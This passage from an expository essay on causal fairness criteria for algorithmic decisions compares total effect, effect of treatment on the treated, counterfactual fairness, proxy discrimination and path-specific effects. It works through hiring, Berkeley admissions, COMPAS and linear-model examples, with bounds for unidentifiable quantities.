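The adjustment formulas also need records for every combination of values they use. If no school in a high-income area had a low-level class, the 25% in the teacher table would be missing, and collecting more records from the same schools would not fill the gap. Makhlouf and colleagues state this requirement, called positivity, as P(a | c) > 0 for every a and c.

Computing TE requires members of both groups at every value of C. Computing ETT for group a requires members of the other group only at values of C where members of group a occur, so ETT can sometimes be computed when TE cannot. In the district without low-level classes in high-income areas, every teacher with a low-level class works in a low-income area, where some colleagues have high-level classes. An analyst could compute the effect on teachers with low-level classes, but could not compute TE because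 that also requires the effect on teachers with high-level classes.

*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) proposes measuring the effect only in the overlap population, meaning people whose features make membership of either group reasonably likely. Each person's weight is the estimated probability that someone with the same features belongs to the opposite group. This makes the estimate more stable, and the paper argues that these people are of particular interest for policy. But the weighting also changes which population the effect describes. Where neighbourhoods are strongly segregated, most residents would get a weight close to zero, and an auditor could miss discrimination against the people who live most separately.

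### Estimates from real data

Makhlouf and colleagues estimate total effects on four data sets common in fairness research. The COMPAS data, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, cover people from Broward County, Florida, and are named after the risk-scoring software the county used.

| Data set | Records | A | Adjusted for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | race | age, unemployment | high or low rate of violent crime |
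| COMPAS | 5,915 people | race | age, sex | violent reoffending within two years |
| German credit | 1,000 people | sex and marital status | age | default on a loan |
| Berkeley | 4,526 applicants | sex | department | admission |

The total effect and the effect of treatment on the treated can each be estimated in several ways. Stratification applies the adjustment formula directly. Weighting counts each person by the inverse of their probability of being in their group given their covariates, so people who are unusual for their group count more. Matching compares each person with similar people in the other group. On the crime data, weighting reduced the difference in unemployment between the groups from 0.68 standard deviations to 0.078, though weighting can only balance recorded covariates.

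For the first three data sets, the observed gap was larger than every causal estimate except the one from matching on the German credit data, which reversed the direction and put the effect at 16.7 points against men. Identifiability guarantees a correct answer only with unlimited data, so with 1,000 records, the choice of estimator can determine which sex appears to be at a disadvantage.

In the Berkeley records, women's admission rate was 14 percentage points lower than men's. This gap is wider than the university-wide one because the records cover only the six largest departments. The causal estimates were zero or in favour of women. However, Makhlouf and colleagues list the department as both a covariate and a mediator, and it cannot be both in the same graph. If applicants' sex affects which department they choose and nothing causes their sex, the total effect on admission is the full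 14 points. The estimates near zero would then measure how departments treat the men and women who apply to them. That is closer to what most people ask about Berkeley, but it is not the total effect. Adjusting for unemployment in the crime data raises the same doubt, since discrimination may well affect who has a job.

Only the Berkeley data record a decision. The other three outcomes are things people did or that happened in their communities, so an effect of race on reoffending does not show whether a risk score was fair. To judge a predictor, an auditor would have to replace these outcomes with its predictions and repeat the analysis.

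These estimates do not include ETT. Makhlouf and colleagues say that researchers do not generally use it for fairness, because bias can be examined in both directions, by imagining the disadvantaged group as advantaged or the reverse. By contrast, a patient who has taken a painful medicine only wants to know how she would have fared without it. But being able to examine both directions seems a better reason to report ETT for both groups than to leave it out. In the teacher example, the two directions give 14.4 and 2.85 points, and reporting only TE would hide the difference.

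Researchers also continue to condition on the group. Zhang and Bareinboim define direct and indirect effects for the members of one group. They also define a spurious effect for disparities that come from confounders, because TE and ETT both leave these disparities out. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* applies these measures to scores that predict reoffending, with birthplace as a confounder and earlier offences as a mediator.

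## No proxy discrimination

To compute a total effect, an analyst still has to imagine everybody belonging to one race or sex. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed varying something more tangible, such as the name on an application.

The analyst goes through the descendants of A and marks some of them as proxies. Formally, a proxy is any descendant of A that somebody has chosen to label as one. In practice, Kilbertus and colleagues have in mind a clearly defined, observable quantity that correlates strongly with A and should not affect the prediction. They mention names, visual features and the languages people speak at home. A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

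P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p')), for all p and p'.

The first P on each side stands for probability and the second for the proxy. To compute one side, the analyst sets the proxy to the same value for everyone, leaves each person's group unchanged, and recomputes whatever the proxy influences. If a firm's software reads applicants' names, the test is whether their scores would have the same distribution if they all had a typical majority name as if they all had a typical minority name.

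*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) recounts a case that shows why names matter. Google's advertising system showed ads suggestive of an arrest more often in searches for names given mainly to Black people than in searches for names given mainly to white people.

### A property of the graph and a test of the predictor

In their survey, Makhlouf and colleagues describe a firm whose hiring decisions depend on applicants' gender, their education and whether they have a mechanical hobby. Gender influences both education and hobbies. If the analyst marks the hobby as a proxy, the decision exhibits what Kilbertus and colleagues call potential proxy discrimination, because of the path gender → hobby → decision. A variable that is not itself a proxy exhibits potential proxy discrimination if some directed path from A (here, gender) reaches it through a proxy.

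The graph is enough to check for potential proxy discrimination, and a predictor without such discrimination always passes the interventional test. A proxy is a descendant of A, so any path from the proxy to the prediction is part of a path from A. If there is no such path, changing the proxy cannot change the prediction. A predictor with such a path can still pass the test, because the proxy's effects along two paths can cancel out, which is why the discrimination is called "potential".

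The survey confuses the two ideas by presenting the graph after the intervention as free of proxy discrimination on the grounds that it has no arrow from gender to hobby. The test always removes that arrow, so its absence doesn't show that the firm passes. The firm still fails if giving everybody a mechanical hobby would change how many people it hires.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving the proxy out of the inputs is enough to prevent proxy discrimination whenever no directed path leads from the proxy to a feature. If hobbies affect nothing else on the form, for example, the firm can stop asking about them. But the language someone speaks at home may affect their school grades, and a predictor that uses the grades then depends on the home language even if it isn't an input.

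### No unresolved discrimination

The proxy criterion allows A to influence the prediction along any path that avoids the proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint. They also describe a skeptic viewpoint, which forbids every influence of A unless the analyst has a reason to accept it. Under the skeptic viewpoint, the analyst marks resolving variables, which are descendants of A that may legitimately affect the decision. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if some directed path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

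In the Berkeley case, a skeptic who accepts department choice as a resolving variable would object only to an influence of sex that bypasses it. Kilbertus warns that accepting department choice as resolving is a strong moral claim, since departments may have put women off through discriminatory policies or a hostile environment. If the analyst accepts no resolving variables, there must be no directed path from A to the prediction. This is the condition in Kusner and colleagues' lemma, so a predictor that meets it is also counterfactually fair.

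The two viewpoints can lead to opposite conclusions about the same firm. Kilbertus suggests that an employer barred from discriminating by country of origin may still require certain language skills. If a firm hires on language skills alone and the analyst marks them as a resolving variable, the firm has no unresolved discrimination. But if the analyst also marks the language spoken at home as a proxy, the firm fails the proxy test, because home language affects language skills. Judging each path separately would settle such conflicts, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider that tedious in practice.

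Checking for unresolved discrimination requires only the graph and the list of resolving variables, but the graph cannot always be learned from data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two models. In the first, A influences a feature X₁, which influences the outcome Y. In the second, A influences Y, Y influences another feature X₂, and X₁ is the sum of A and X₂. With suitable equations, both models produce exactly the same records, and the best predictor of Y equals X₁ in both. If X₁ is a resolving variable, this predictor has no unresolved discrimination in the first model. In the second, Kilbertus and colleagues treat the predictor as a combination of A and X₂, so A influences it without going through X₁, and it has unresolved discrimination. This result depends on that choice, since a program that took X₁ as its input would make the same predictions without unresolved discrimination.

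### Changing a name and changing a race

Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on proxies because interventions on race or gender are hard to conceptualise, especially for an individual, and no randomised trial could carry them out. They add that data sets often contain only imperfect measurements of A. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells Kilbertus's thought experiment about a pregnant woman whose job application an employer rejects. To ask what would have happened if she had been a man, one has to decide whether this man was born male or the recruiter only perceived him as male, and whether he is pregnant. The comparison becomes meaningless if the imagined person differs too much from the real one.

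Changing a name raises none of these questions, and researchers have done it many times in audit studies, which send employers applications that differ in some chosen detail. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes one in which changing the race associated with an applicant's name changed how often employers offered interviews, regardless of résumé quality. Kilbertus mentions a randomised study in India which found, without changing any child's caste, that teachers gave lower marks to exams that appeared to come from lower-caste children.

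These experiments measure the effect of what a recruiter or teacher perceives, which leaves open whether race or caste is itself a cause. The statistician Paul Holland held that there is "no causation without manipulation". *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) explains that, on his view, only something a person undergoes can be a cause, so an attribute never can. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, describe a wider family of theories on which X causes Y only if one can change Y by changing X. Philosophers have objected that such theories are circular and that they make causation depend on whether anyone can actually change X. Pearl's approach belongs to a later family that tries to avoid both problems. In his models, an intervention replaces an equation, whether or not anyone could make the corresponding change in the world.

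Kusner and colleagues think it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on A as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could do them all together. One example is changing the name on an application, which they describe as an intervention on "race perception". They think people can call unfairness real because the causal chains from race to the outcome are plausible, even if nobody can manipulate them. Sen and Wasow, whom *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* cites, similarly treat race as made up of parts, some of which a researcher could in theory manipulate.

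This is a good answer to Holland, but an analyst who wants to estimate an effect still has to say which interventions the shorthand covers. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) argues that work on causal fairness has widely overlooked the timing and nature of the imagined change. If a person's sex changes at conception, their schooling, career and grades may all change with it. If only a recruiter's perception of their sex changes, on the day of the interview, all of these stay the same. The two interventions can have very different effects on the same hiring decision.

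The answer may also differ between attributes. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) treats biological sex as in effect random at birth, unlike race and social gender. It concludes that simply comparing men and women can give the total effect of biological sex, but that estimating the effect of race requires knowing how the other variables are causally related. Even for sex, the comparison can give a wrong estimate when the data cover only some people, as Fawkes and colleagues found with the Adult data set.

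Other critics object to how causal graphs represent sex and race, rather than to whether researchers can manipulate them. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social relations and meanings make these categories what they are, and that sex and race are not physical or genealogical traits with social effects. A causal graph of admissions has an arrow from sex to choice of department. But if the expectation that women will study certain subjects is part of what it means socially to be a woman, the arrow runs from sex to a part of itself. A researcher who changes sex while holding the department fixed, in order to measure the direct effect of sex, is then wrong to assume that the two are separate.

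*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also raises the concern that imagining a person with a different social attribute requires first defining the social categories, which people disagree about. Causal studies often implicitly assume that race is a trait fixed at birth, but Fawkes and colleagues note that this view is largely unpopular in the social sciences.

Intervening on proxies avoids part of this problem. Researchers who disagree about what race is can agree on what it means to replace one name with another on a form. But the graph still includes A. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a descendant of A, so someone who rejects the arrow from race to home language must also deny that home language fits the definition, but can still accept an experiment that changes it. A also matters when the analyst estimates the proxy's influence from records.

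### Removing a proxy's influence in a linear model

Suppose P is a score for how familiar an applicant's name sounds to employers. X is the average rating from the applicant's past employers, who favoured people with familiar names. A is 1 for members of the majority and 0 for everyone else. Majority applicants have more familiar names on average, and also get better ratings for reasons unrelated to their names, such as better schools. With simple coefficients, the example that Kilbertus and colleagues use becomes:

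- P = A + N_P
- X = A + 2P + N_X
- Ŷ = λ_P·P + λ_X·X

N_P and N_X are latent variables, independent of each other and of A, and the two λs are weights that the designer chooses. The procedure has four steps:

1. Intervene on the proxy. Replace the equation for P with P = p.
2. Substitute the equation for X into the predictor. This gives Ŷ = (λ_P + 2λ_X)p + λ_X(A + N_X).
3. Require that the distribution of Ŷ not depend on p. The second term does not contain p, so λ_P + 2λ_X must be zero, and λ_P = −2λ_X.
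4. Fit the remaining weight to the training data. The predictor is now Ŷ = λ_X(X − 2P), and only λ_X is free.

In the paper's general version, the coefficient of P in the equation for X is β, and the predictor is λ_X(X − βP).

For example, an applicant might have a name score of P = 3 and a rating of X = 8. If everybody's name score were 0, this applicant's rating would be 2. A predictor equal to X would therefore fall from 8 to 2, but X − 2P would stay at 2, because 8 − 2 × 3 = 2 and 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. To remove the influence of the name, the predictor has to take the name as an input, just as the fair insurer in the red car example had to use race.

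The designer needed to know only one number, the coefficient of 2 with which the name score affects the rating. Step 1 deletes the equation for P, so it doesn't matter how group membership leads to a name. The designer also never has to split the sum A + N_X, so there is no need to work out an applicant's N_X or how much A adds to the rating. FairLearning would also subtract the influence of A, which requires knowing the coefficients of A. However, X − 2P equals A + N_X, which is on average one point higher for the majority. Under the benevolent viewpoint, this difference is acceptable because it does not come from the name.

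Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the predictor need not be linear. If the proxy's influence on X is linear and additive, any function of X − 2P passes the test. For more general models, they require that the designer be able to separate the proxy's contribution from everything else and neutralise it, a condition they call expressibility. They explain that the designer can subtract a contribution that the proxy adds, and divide by a factor that depends only on the proxy and is never zero. It is unclear how to remove a proxy that enters through an expression such as sin(e^(X₁·P)), where X₁ is another feature.

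A weaker version of the criterion requires only that the average prediction stay the same when the proxy changes. Any predictor of the form λ(X − E[X | do(P)]) + c, where λ and c are constants, satisfies it whatever the equation for X, so the designer needs to know only how the proxy changes the average of X.

Kilbertus and colleagues also define a version that compares predictions at a fixed X and call its violation individual proxy discrimination. The predictor X − 2P violates it because two applicants who both have a rating of 8 get different predictions if their name scores differ. They acknowledge that this version, like the comparison of drivers with equally red cars, may compare different kinds of people.

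The same method works less well for unresolved discrimination. If a resolving variable E, such as education, replaces the name score in the same equations, the designer wants to keep A's influence on X through E and remove its direct influence on X. If the predictor uses only E and X, the only systematic way to do this is to give X a weight of zero, which also discards the part of X that depends on education. If the predictor may also use A, λ_E·E + λ_X(X − A) removes exactly the direct part, but the firm would have to know each applicant's race or sex when it decides, and how much A adds to X.

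### Estimating the proxy's influence

A firm that does not know the coefficient 2 has to estimate it, but a least-squares regression of past ratings on name scores gives the wrong value. If A and N_P have the same variance, the slope is 2 + Var(A)/Var(P) = 2.5. The extra 0.5 arises because people with familiar names more often belong to the majority, whose ratings are higher for other reasons too. The predictor X − 2.5P would overcorrect, lowering the prediction by half a point for each additional point of familiarity.

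Kilbertus and colleagues therefore warn against subtracting E[X | P], the average of X among people observed with a given proxy value, when the criterion requires E[X | do(P)]. In their example, the two are equal only if A does not influence P or does not influence X directly. A proxy depends on A by definition, so the substitution is valid here only if the group affects the ratings through names alone.

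Including A in the regression solves the problem because the coefficient of P is then 2. A firm that wants to remove the influence of names may therefore have to record its applicants' race to estimate the model, even though the final predictor does not use it. Another variable can sometimes take the place of A. If the majority's other advantage comes entirely from better schools, and names do not affect which school people attend, adjusting for the school is enough.

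This is the back-door adjustment from the previous section, with the proxy as the cause and A as the confounder. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) confirms that the criterion has the same form as one based on total effect, with P in place of A. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) allows the protected attribute A to be listed as a proxy. If A is the only proxy listed, the test requires the total effect to be zero.

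Like other effects of interventions, the proxy's effect is always identifiable in a Markovian model but only sometimes in a semi-Markovian one. When the proxy is a name, its effect is likely to be confounded, because parents choose the name, and their income and education may affect both that choice and the child's later record. If the data omit the parents' income and education, adjusting for race alone leaves some confounding. Kilbertus and colleagues point to instrumental variables as a common remedy. An instrument, which changes the proxy but has no other connection with the feature, can be hard to find.

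Positivity matters here too, and it is harder to satisfy the more closely a proxy tracks A. If names divided the two groups perfectly, we could not use the data to separate the effect of a name from the effect of A. With a linear equation, though, partial overlap is enough to separate them.

An experiment can avoid the problem if the question is only how a decision-maker reacts to the proxy. An auditor can submit the same application under two names and compare the scores. This measures a smaller effect than the one in the linear example, because a new name on the form does not change the ratings past employers have already given. Software that ignores names and relies on those ratings would give both applications the same score, yet it would fail the criterion if P stands for a person's lifelong name. The analyst therefore has to specify in the graph which of these interventions do(P = p)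 means, and whoever draws up the list of proxies has to decide which one the firm should be responsible for.

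## What each criterion misses

No proxy discrimination involves a different intervention from the other three criteria, so it can give a different result from any of them. The other three all involve changing a person's group and can be ordered by strictness. A counterfactually fair predictor has zero effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) in every group, and a predictor with zero ETT in every group has zero total effect (TE), but neither implication holds in reverse.

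Both proofs consist of taking an average. Counterfactual fairness requires P(y_a | x, a) = P(y_a' | x, a) for every record x. Multiplying both sides by P(x | a), the share of group a with that record, and adding over all records gives P(y_a | a) = P(y_a' | a), which means that ETT is zero. If ETT is also zero in the other group, then

P(y_a) = P(y_a | a) P(a) + P(y_a | a') P(a') = P(y_a' | a) P(a) + P(y_a' | a') P(a') = P(y_a'),

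and TE is zero. With more than two groups, the argument works if ETT is zero for every pair.

Zero ETT does not imply counterfactual fairness. In the example of the schools that steer girls and boys towards opposite subjects, half of each sex gets an offer and half would have got one as the other sex, so the ETT is zero. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different.

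Zero TE does not imply zero ETT either. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women and half are under 40. Of the women, 80% are under 40, compared with 20% of the men. The firm hires 50% of the younger men and 30% of the younger women, but 30% of the older men and 50% of the older women. Suppose also that age meets the back-door criterion. Being a man then raises the chance of being hired by 0.2 for younger applicants and lowers it by 0.2 for older ones. The two age groups are the same size, so TE is zero. But for the women, the average effect of being a man is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.12, and for the men it is −0.12. The firm hires 34% of each sex, so demographic parity holds as well. Both groups still have grounds for complaint, because the firm would have hired 46% of the women if they had been men and 46% of the men if they had been women.

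This example simplifies one by Plečko and Bareinboim, who call one measure more powerful than another if the second must be zero whenever the first is. By that standard, a comparison within each age group is more powerful than ETT here, and it shows the full 20-point effects. It also needs no structural equations, because the evidence does not include a mediator.

Comparing subgroups can also show that part of an accusation against a firm is unfounded. In another example, a company's hiring puts women at a disadvantage of about 9 points overall, but there is no gap among the most highly educated applicants, whom the company says it mainly cares about.

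### Offsetting discrimination

Kusner and colleagues argue for going beyond TE because the average effect can be zero even when there is strong discrimination against half of the population, if there is equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half. A firm might reply that each of its applicants would fare about the same in either group. Kusner and colleagues call this "just a counterfactual claim in disguise". The reply compares how the same people would fare in two worlds, and a zero TE is no evidence that they would fare the same.

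The offsetting can be deliberate. Makhlouf and colleagues warn of masking, in which prejudiced decision-makers hide what they are doing, and note that group-level criteria are easier to game. An employer could reject well-qualified women and balance the numbers by hiring women it would have rejected had they been men. The survey recommends individual-level criteria where masking is likely or where discrimination may target a combination of attributes, such as race and sex together.

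A stricter criterion protects people only if someone can compute it. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), analysts are more likely to need assumptions beyond the data when they estimate finer effects. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), a study of credit decisions, cites a review of 414 articles from 2013 to 2024 that found no study applying counterfactual fairness to real credit data. The review attributed this to the difficulty of specifying a causal graph.

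I think each side is partly right but claims too much. Kusner and colleagues show that a zero TE does not prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair, but a non-zero TE or ETT still proves that it is not, because of the implications above. That proof needs no structural equations, so the weaker criteria do protect people in the cases they detect. The reply overlooks that a designer can guarantee counterfactual fairness by leaving out the descendants of A, without computing any counterfactual.

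An auditor may find a total effect of zero within every group of people with the same confounders. To conclude more, the auditor needs an assumption about individuals, and Kusner and colleagues are right that it should be explicit. But even their own definition, counterfactual fairness, can miss effects on individuals. If a firm has two interviewers, one who accepts only men and one who accepts only women, it satisfies the definition because the opposite effects cancel among applicants with the same record.

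### Names within a group

In the linear model of the previous section, name familiarity is P = A + N_P and an applicant's rating is X = A + 2P + N_X. Three predictors are enough to show that the proxy test and counterfactual fairness are independent:

- X − 2P passes the proxy test, as before. But it equals A + N_X, so the same applicant would score one point higher as a member of the majority, and it is not counterfactually fair.
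- P − A equals N_P, a latent variable that group membership does not affect, so it is counterfactually fair. But if everybody's name score were p, the predictions would be p − A, which rise with p. It fails the proxy test.
- X − A − 2P equals N_X and passes both.

P − A measures how familiar a name is compared with the average for the applicant's own group. Nobody gains from belonging to the majority, but an applicant with an unusual name loses out to others in the same group. Counterfactual fairness allows this because it forbids only the influence of A, but someone who thinks names are irrelevant to the job will still object.

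The same predictors show that the proxy test is independent of TE and ETT, which are both 1 for X − 2P and both 0 for P − A. The proxy test is also an average, so it can miss effects that offset each other. If one office favours familiar names and another favours unfamiliar ones, giving everyone the same name may leave the total number of offers unchanged.

### Effects that cancel inside one person

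A criterion can miss an effect even without averaging over people. In Plečko and Bareinboim's salary example, the executive gives men an extra point, which offsets the point by which they perform worse on average. Under the linear equations, TE and ETT are therefore zero and counterfactual fairness holds. Yet a woman earns one point less than a man who performs equally well, and the executive's rule explicitly uses sex. Looking at smaller groups would not help, because the two effects cancel within each individual.

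TE can also be non-zero when the decision-maker ignores A. The firm with technical and clerical divisions in the first section has a TE of 14 points, all of it through the choice of division. Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure admissible for a mechanism if it is zero whenever the mechanism is absent. TE is not admissible for direct influence, since the firm has a non-zero TE without any direct influence. It is not admissible for indirect influence either.

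Their remedy is to split it. The natural direct effect changes A in the decision but leaves each mediator at the value it would have had without the change:

NDE = P(y_{a', W_a}) − P(y_a).

The natural indirect effect does the reverse. It changes the mediators and leaves A unchanged in the decision. If we use salaries instead of probabilities, being male has a direct effect of +1 and an indirect effect of −1. Both effects are identifiable in a Markovian model, but they are still averages. In the original version of the hiring example with two age groups, the natural direct effect is zero.

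### Gaps that come from before A

Plečko and Bareinboim also object that interventions on A cannot detect spurious effects, the disparities that come from confounders. Suppose applicants' home region influences both their likely ethnic group and which office handles their application. The northern office makes offers to 60% of its applicants and the southern office to 30%. If 80% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants come from the north, 54% of majority applicants and 36% of minority applicants get offers.

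No office looks at ethnicity, and changing an applicant's ethnicity would leave the application on the same desk. TE and ETT are therefore zero, and the firm is counterfactually fair. The proxy test cannot help, because the region is a cause of A and so cannot be a proxy. To measure the gap, Plečko and Bareinboim compare the two groups under the same value of A:

SE = P(y_a | a') − P(y_a | a).

With a for the majority, this is 36% − 54% = −18 points, the entire difference.

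"Spurious" is a statistical term, and a spurious effect can still be harmful. The firm has a decent defence if the northern office simply has more vacancies, but not if managers set a higher bar in the south because of who lives there. Kusner and colleagues advise protecting the causes of A as well, which would bring the region under the criterion, but the firm would then fail in both cases.

### Influences people may want to allow

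Counterfactual fairness and TE also have the opposite problem, because they count every influence of A as unfair. If Berkeley's departments treated men and women alike and sex affected only where people applied, the university would still fail both criteria. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues from a hypothetical case that counterfactual fairness is not necessary for fairness, and proposes a modified criterion called causal relevance fairness.

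Kusner and colleagues discuss Berkeley in their supplement and regard the choice of course as the applicant's own. If sex affects admission only through that choice, they suggest that one might not treat sex as a protected attribute at all. If sex also affects admission directly, they propose path-dependent counterfactual fairness. The analyst lists the paths from A that are unfair and collects in C the features that lie on none of them. The requirement becomes

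P(Ŷ_{A←a, C←c}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a', C←c}(U) = y | X = x, A = a),

where c is what the record shows for C. At Berkeley, the applicant's department stays fixed and only the direct influence of sex remains.

How hard the repaired criterion is to apply depends on which features the analyst accepts. When every mediator is acceptable and the model is Markovian, the repair makes the criterion easier to apply. Nothing in the record has to be recomputed, so the right-hand side is P(Ŷ = y | X = x, A = a'), which can be computed directly from the data. When the record also contains a mediator that the analyst does not accept, the analyst again needs that mediator's value in the other group, and the w-graph problem returns.

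A feature that lies on both acceptable and unacceptable paths is worse. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe a college where race affects educational opportunities. Opportunities affect how well prepared an applicant is, and preparation affects the admissions test. Opportunities also affect the test score directly, for instance through coaching. Suppose the college accepts differences in preparation but not the effect of coaching. The imagined applicant then has to be put together piece by piece:

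1. Recompute the applicant's opportunities for the other race.
2. Keep the preparation that resulted from the opportunities the applicant really had.
3. Compute a test score from the recomputed opportunities and the real preparation.
4. Make the decision with that score and the applicant's real race.

The calculation uses two values of the same person's opportunities, one from each world, and no data set contains such pairs. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness because it must take its value for one group along one path and its value for another group along the other. Makhlouf and colleagues give the general rule for Markovian models: a path-specific effect is not identifiable if some variable on the chosen path also reaches the outcome by a causal path outside the chosen set. In that case, even the effect's average over the whole population is not identifiable, whereas the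 average total effect would be easy to identify. The problem does not arise if the two mediators are separate, as education and hobbies are in the survey's hiring example.

Hidden causes can make the direct and indirect parts of TE unidentifiable, even when TE itself is identifiable. This may happen if an applicant's confidence affects both the choice of department and the impression made on the admissions staff. *Decomposing Discrimination* uses interventional effects, which remain identifiable when A influences a variable that confounds the mediator and the outcome. They replace the mediator value a particular person would have had with a random draw from a group's distribution. They therefore no longer compare people with themselves, which was the main attraction of counterfactual fairness.

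### Admission by lottery

Zhang and colleagues use university admissions to argue for counterfactual fairness, which they say corrects for the educational barriers that applicants of each sex have faced. Nilforoshan and colleagues study a similar admissions example and find that counterfactual fairness leads to admission by lottery.

Their college knows only an applicant's race and test score, and has places for a fixed share of applicants. Among people with any given score, some would have had each other possible score if their race had been different. Under these conditions, a counterfactually fair college must admit everyone with the same probability. The proof is short:

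1. Take an applicant whose record gets the highest admission probability, m.
2. Fairness requires m to equal the average admission probability over all the records this applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everybody in the other group has probability m.
3. For anyone else in the first group, the required average now runs over records that all have probability m. They must have it too.

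The technical and clerical hiring model gives the same result. The only counterfactually fair rules based on sex and division are those that give all four kinds of applicant an equal chance.

If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could base admissions only on age. The exception is a model in which changing race shifts every score by the same constant, c. Cut-offs that differ by c between races are then fair, much as subtracting the effect of race was fair in the red car example. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores differently.

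Suppose decision-makers all want to admit students likely to graduate, but attach different weights, zero or more, to admitting students from an underrepresented group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them would prefer another policy that fills no more places. "Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" proves that, under mild conditions and for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or a path-specific version of it is strongly Pareto dominated. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 applicants, the best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission, and other policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

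This is a strong objection to anyone who supports the criterion because they expect it to help a disadvantaged group. It is weaker against someone who values equal treatment across the two worlds for its own sake, because the theorem does not include that preference. The objection also assumes that graduation is a goal, but Kusner and colleagues think such outcomes may themselves be biased.

The theorem does not cover TE or ETT, and in this example they require much less. Nothing in the model influences race, so both are zero whenever the college admits the two groups at equal rates. Fairness at every score requires the lottery, but equal rates can be achieved by setting a separate cut-off for each group and taking the best-prepared applicants from both. This policy admits as many students from the underrepresented group as the lottery does, and more of the admitted students graduate.

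### The ladder and the four criteria

Makhlouf and colleagues also rank the other criteria by ladder level, with demographic parity at the lowest. No unresolved discrimination falls between the lowest and middle levels because it needs a causal graph as well as data. No proxy discrimination is on the middle level with total effect. ETT is on the top level with counterfactual fairness, although it is much easier to compute in a Markovian model.

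ETT belongs at the top of the ladder because P(y_a' | a) combines people's actual group, a, with the decisions they would have received in group a'. But it conditions only on the group. In a Markovian model, the recorded confounders capture everything that group membership reveals about the other causes of the decision, so members of group a' with the same confounders can stand in for members of group a. Counterfactual fairness also conditions on the mediators, which reveal something about unrecorded latent causes, so no group can stand in this way. Questions at the same level of the ladder can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

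| Criterion | What it changes | What must be known | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | A, for the whole population | Which features are confounders, with records of them | Opposite effects on different people; direct and indirect effects that cancel; gaps due to confounders |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | A, for the members of one group | The same as for total effect, in a Markovian model | Opposite effects within the group; direct and indirect effects that cancel; gaps due to confounders |
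| Counterfactual fairness | A, for people with one record | Usually the full causal model; the graph is enough if the predictor uses no descendants of A | Opposite effects among people with the same record; direct and indirect effects that cancel; gaps due to confounders |
| No proxy discrimination | The proxy, for the whole population | Which descendants of A are proxies, and what confounds them with the prediction | Any influence of A that bypasses the proxies; opposite effects of a proxy on different people |

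## Bounds and partial knowledge in place of the full model

When nobody can supply the structural equations, an analyst can still work out how much the answer varies among the models that fit the data. Suppose a firm would make offers to 50% of its applicants if they all had A = a₀, and to 60% if they all had A = a₁. Without confounding, these are the two groups' offer rates in the records. Each applicant responds to a change of group in one of four ways. If k is the share who would get an offer only under a₀, the two rates fix the other shares:

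| Offer under a₀ | Offer under a₁ | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.5 − k |
| yes | no | k |
| no | yes | 0.1 + k |
| no | no | 0.4 − k |

No share can be negative, so k lies between 0 and 0.4. The decision would change for k + (0.1 + k) = 0.1 + 2k of the applicants, which can be anything from 10% to 90%.

If a₁ never makes anyone worse off, k is zero and the figure is exactly 10%. This assumption, called monotonicity, is reasonable for software that adds points for belonging to a₁, but wrong for the firm with two interviewers who each accept only one sex. A lower offer rate under a₁ in the records would refute the assumption, but records cannot confirm it.

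The range from 10% to 90% is for the stricter version of counterfactual fairness, which applies to each person's own decision. Under the 2017 definition, the difference is exactly 10 points if the record contains only the group, and a range if the record also contains a mediator.

### Bounding the effect of a mediator

In the hiring model, the technical division makes offers to 80% of its applicants and the clerical division to 10%, whatever their sex. A woman in the clerical division would, as a man, have chosen one division or the other, so her chance of an offer as a man must lie between 10% and 80%. With one mediator W, the general form of this reasoning is

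min P(Ŷ = y | w', a') ≤ P(Ŷ_{a'} = y | w, a) ≤ max P(Ŷ = y | w', a'),

where the minimum and maximum run over the values w' of the mediator. Wu, Zhang and Wu published a closed-form bound for Markovian models in 2019, in the paper that gave the graph condition for identifiability.

The formula above ignores how many men choose each division. *PC-Fairness* uses that information too. Wu and colleagues compute the tightest possible interval in four steps:

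1. Replace the latent variables with response types, like the four in the first example.
2. Write each frequency in the data as a sum of the shares of these types.
3. Write the counterfactual effect as a sum of the same shares, divided by the known probability of the evidence.
4. Search all the shares that reproduce the data for the smallest and largest effect. Because every expression is a sum, this is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

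The only unknown number in the hiring model is the share of people who would choose the technical division as women but not as men. This share can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The table shows how much an applicant's chance of an offer could change, in percentage points, if their sex were different.

| Record | Simple formula | Response types |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, clerical | 0 to +70 | +28 to +70 |
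| Woman, technical | −70 to 0 | −42 to 0 |
| Man, clerical | 0 to +70 | 0 to +70 |
| Man, technical | −70 to 0 | −50 to −20 |

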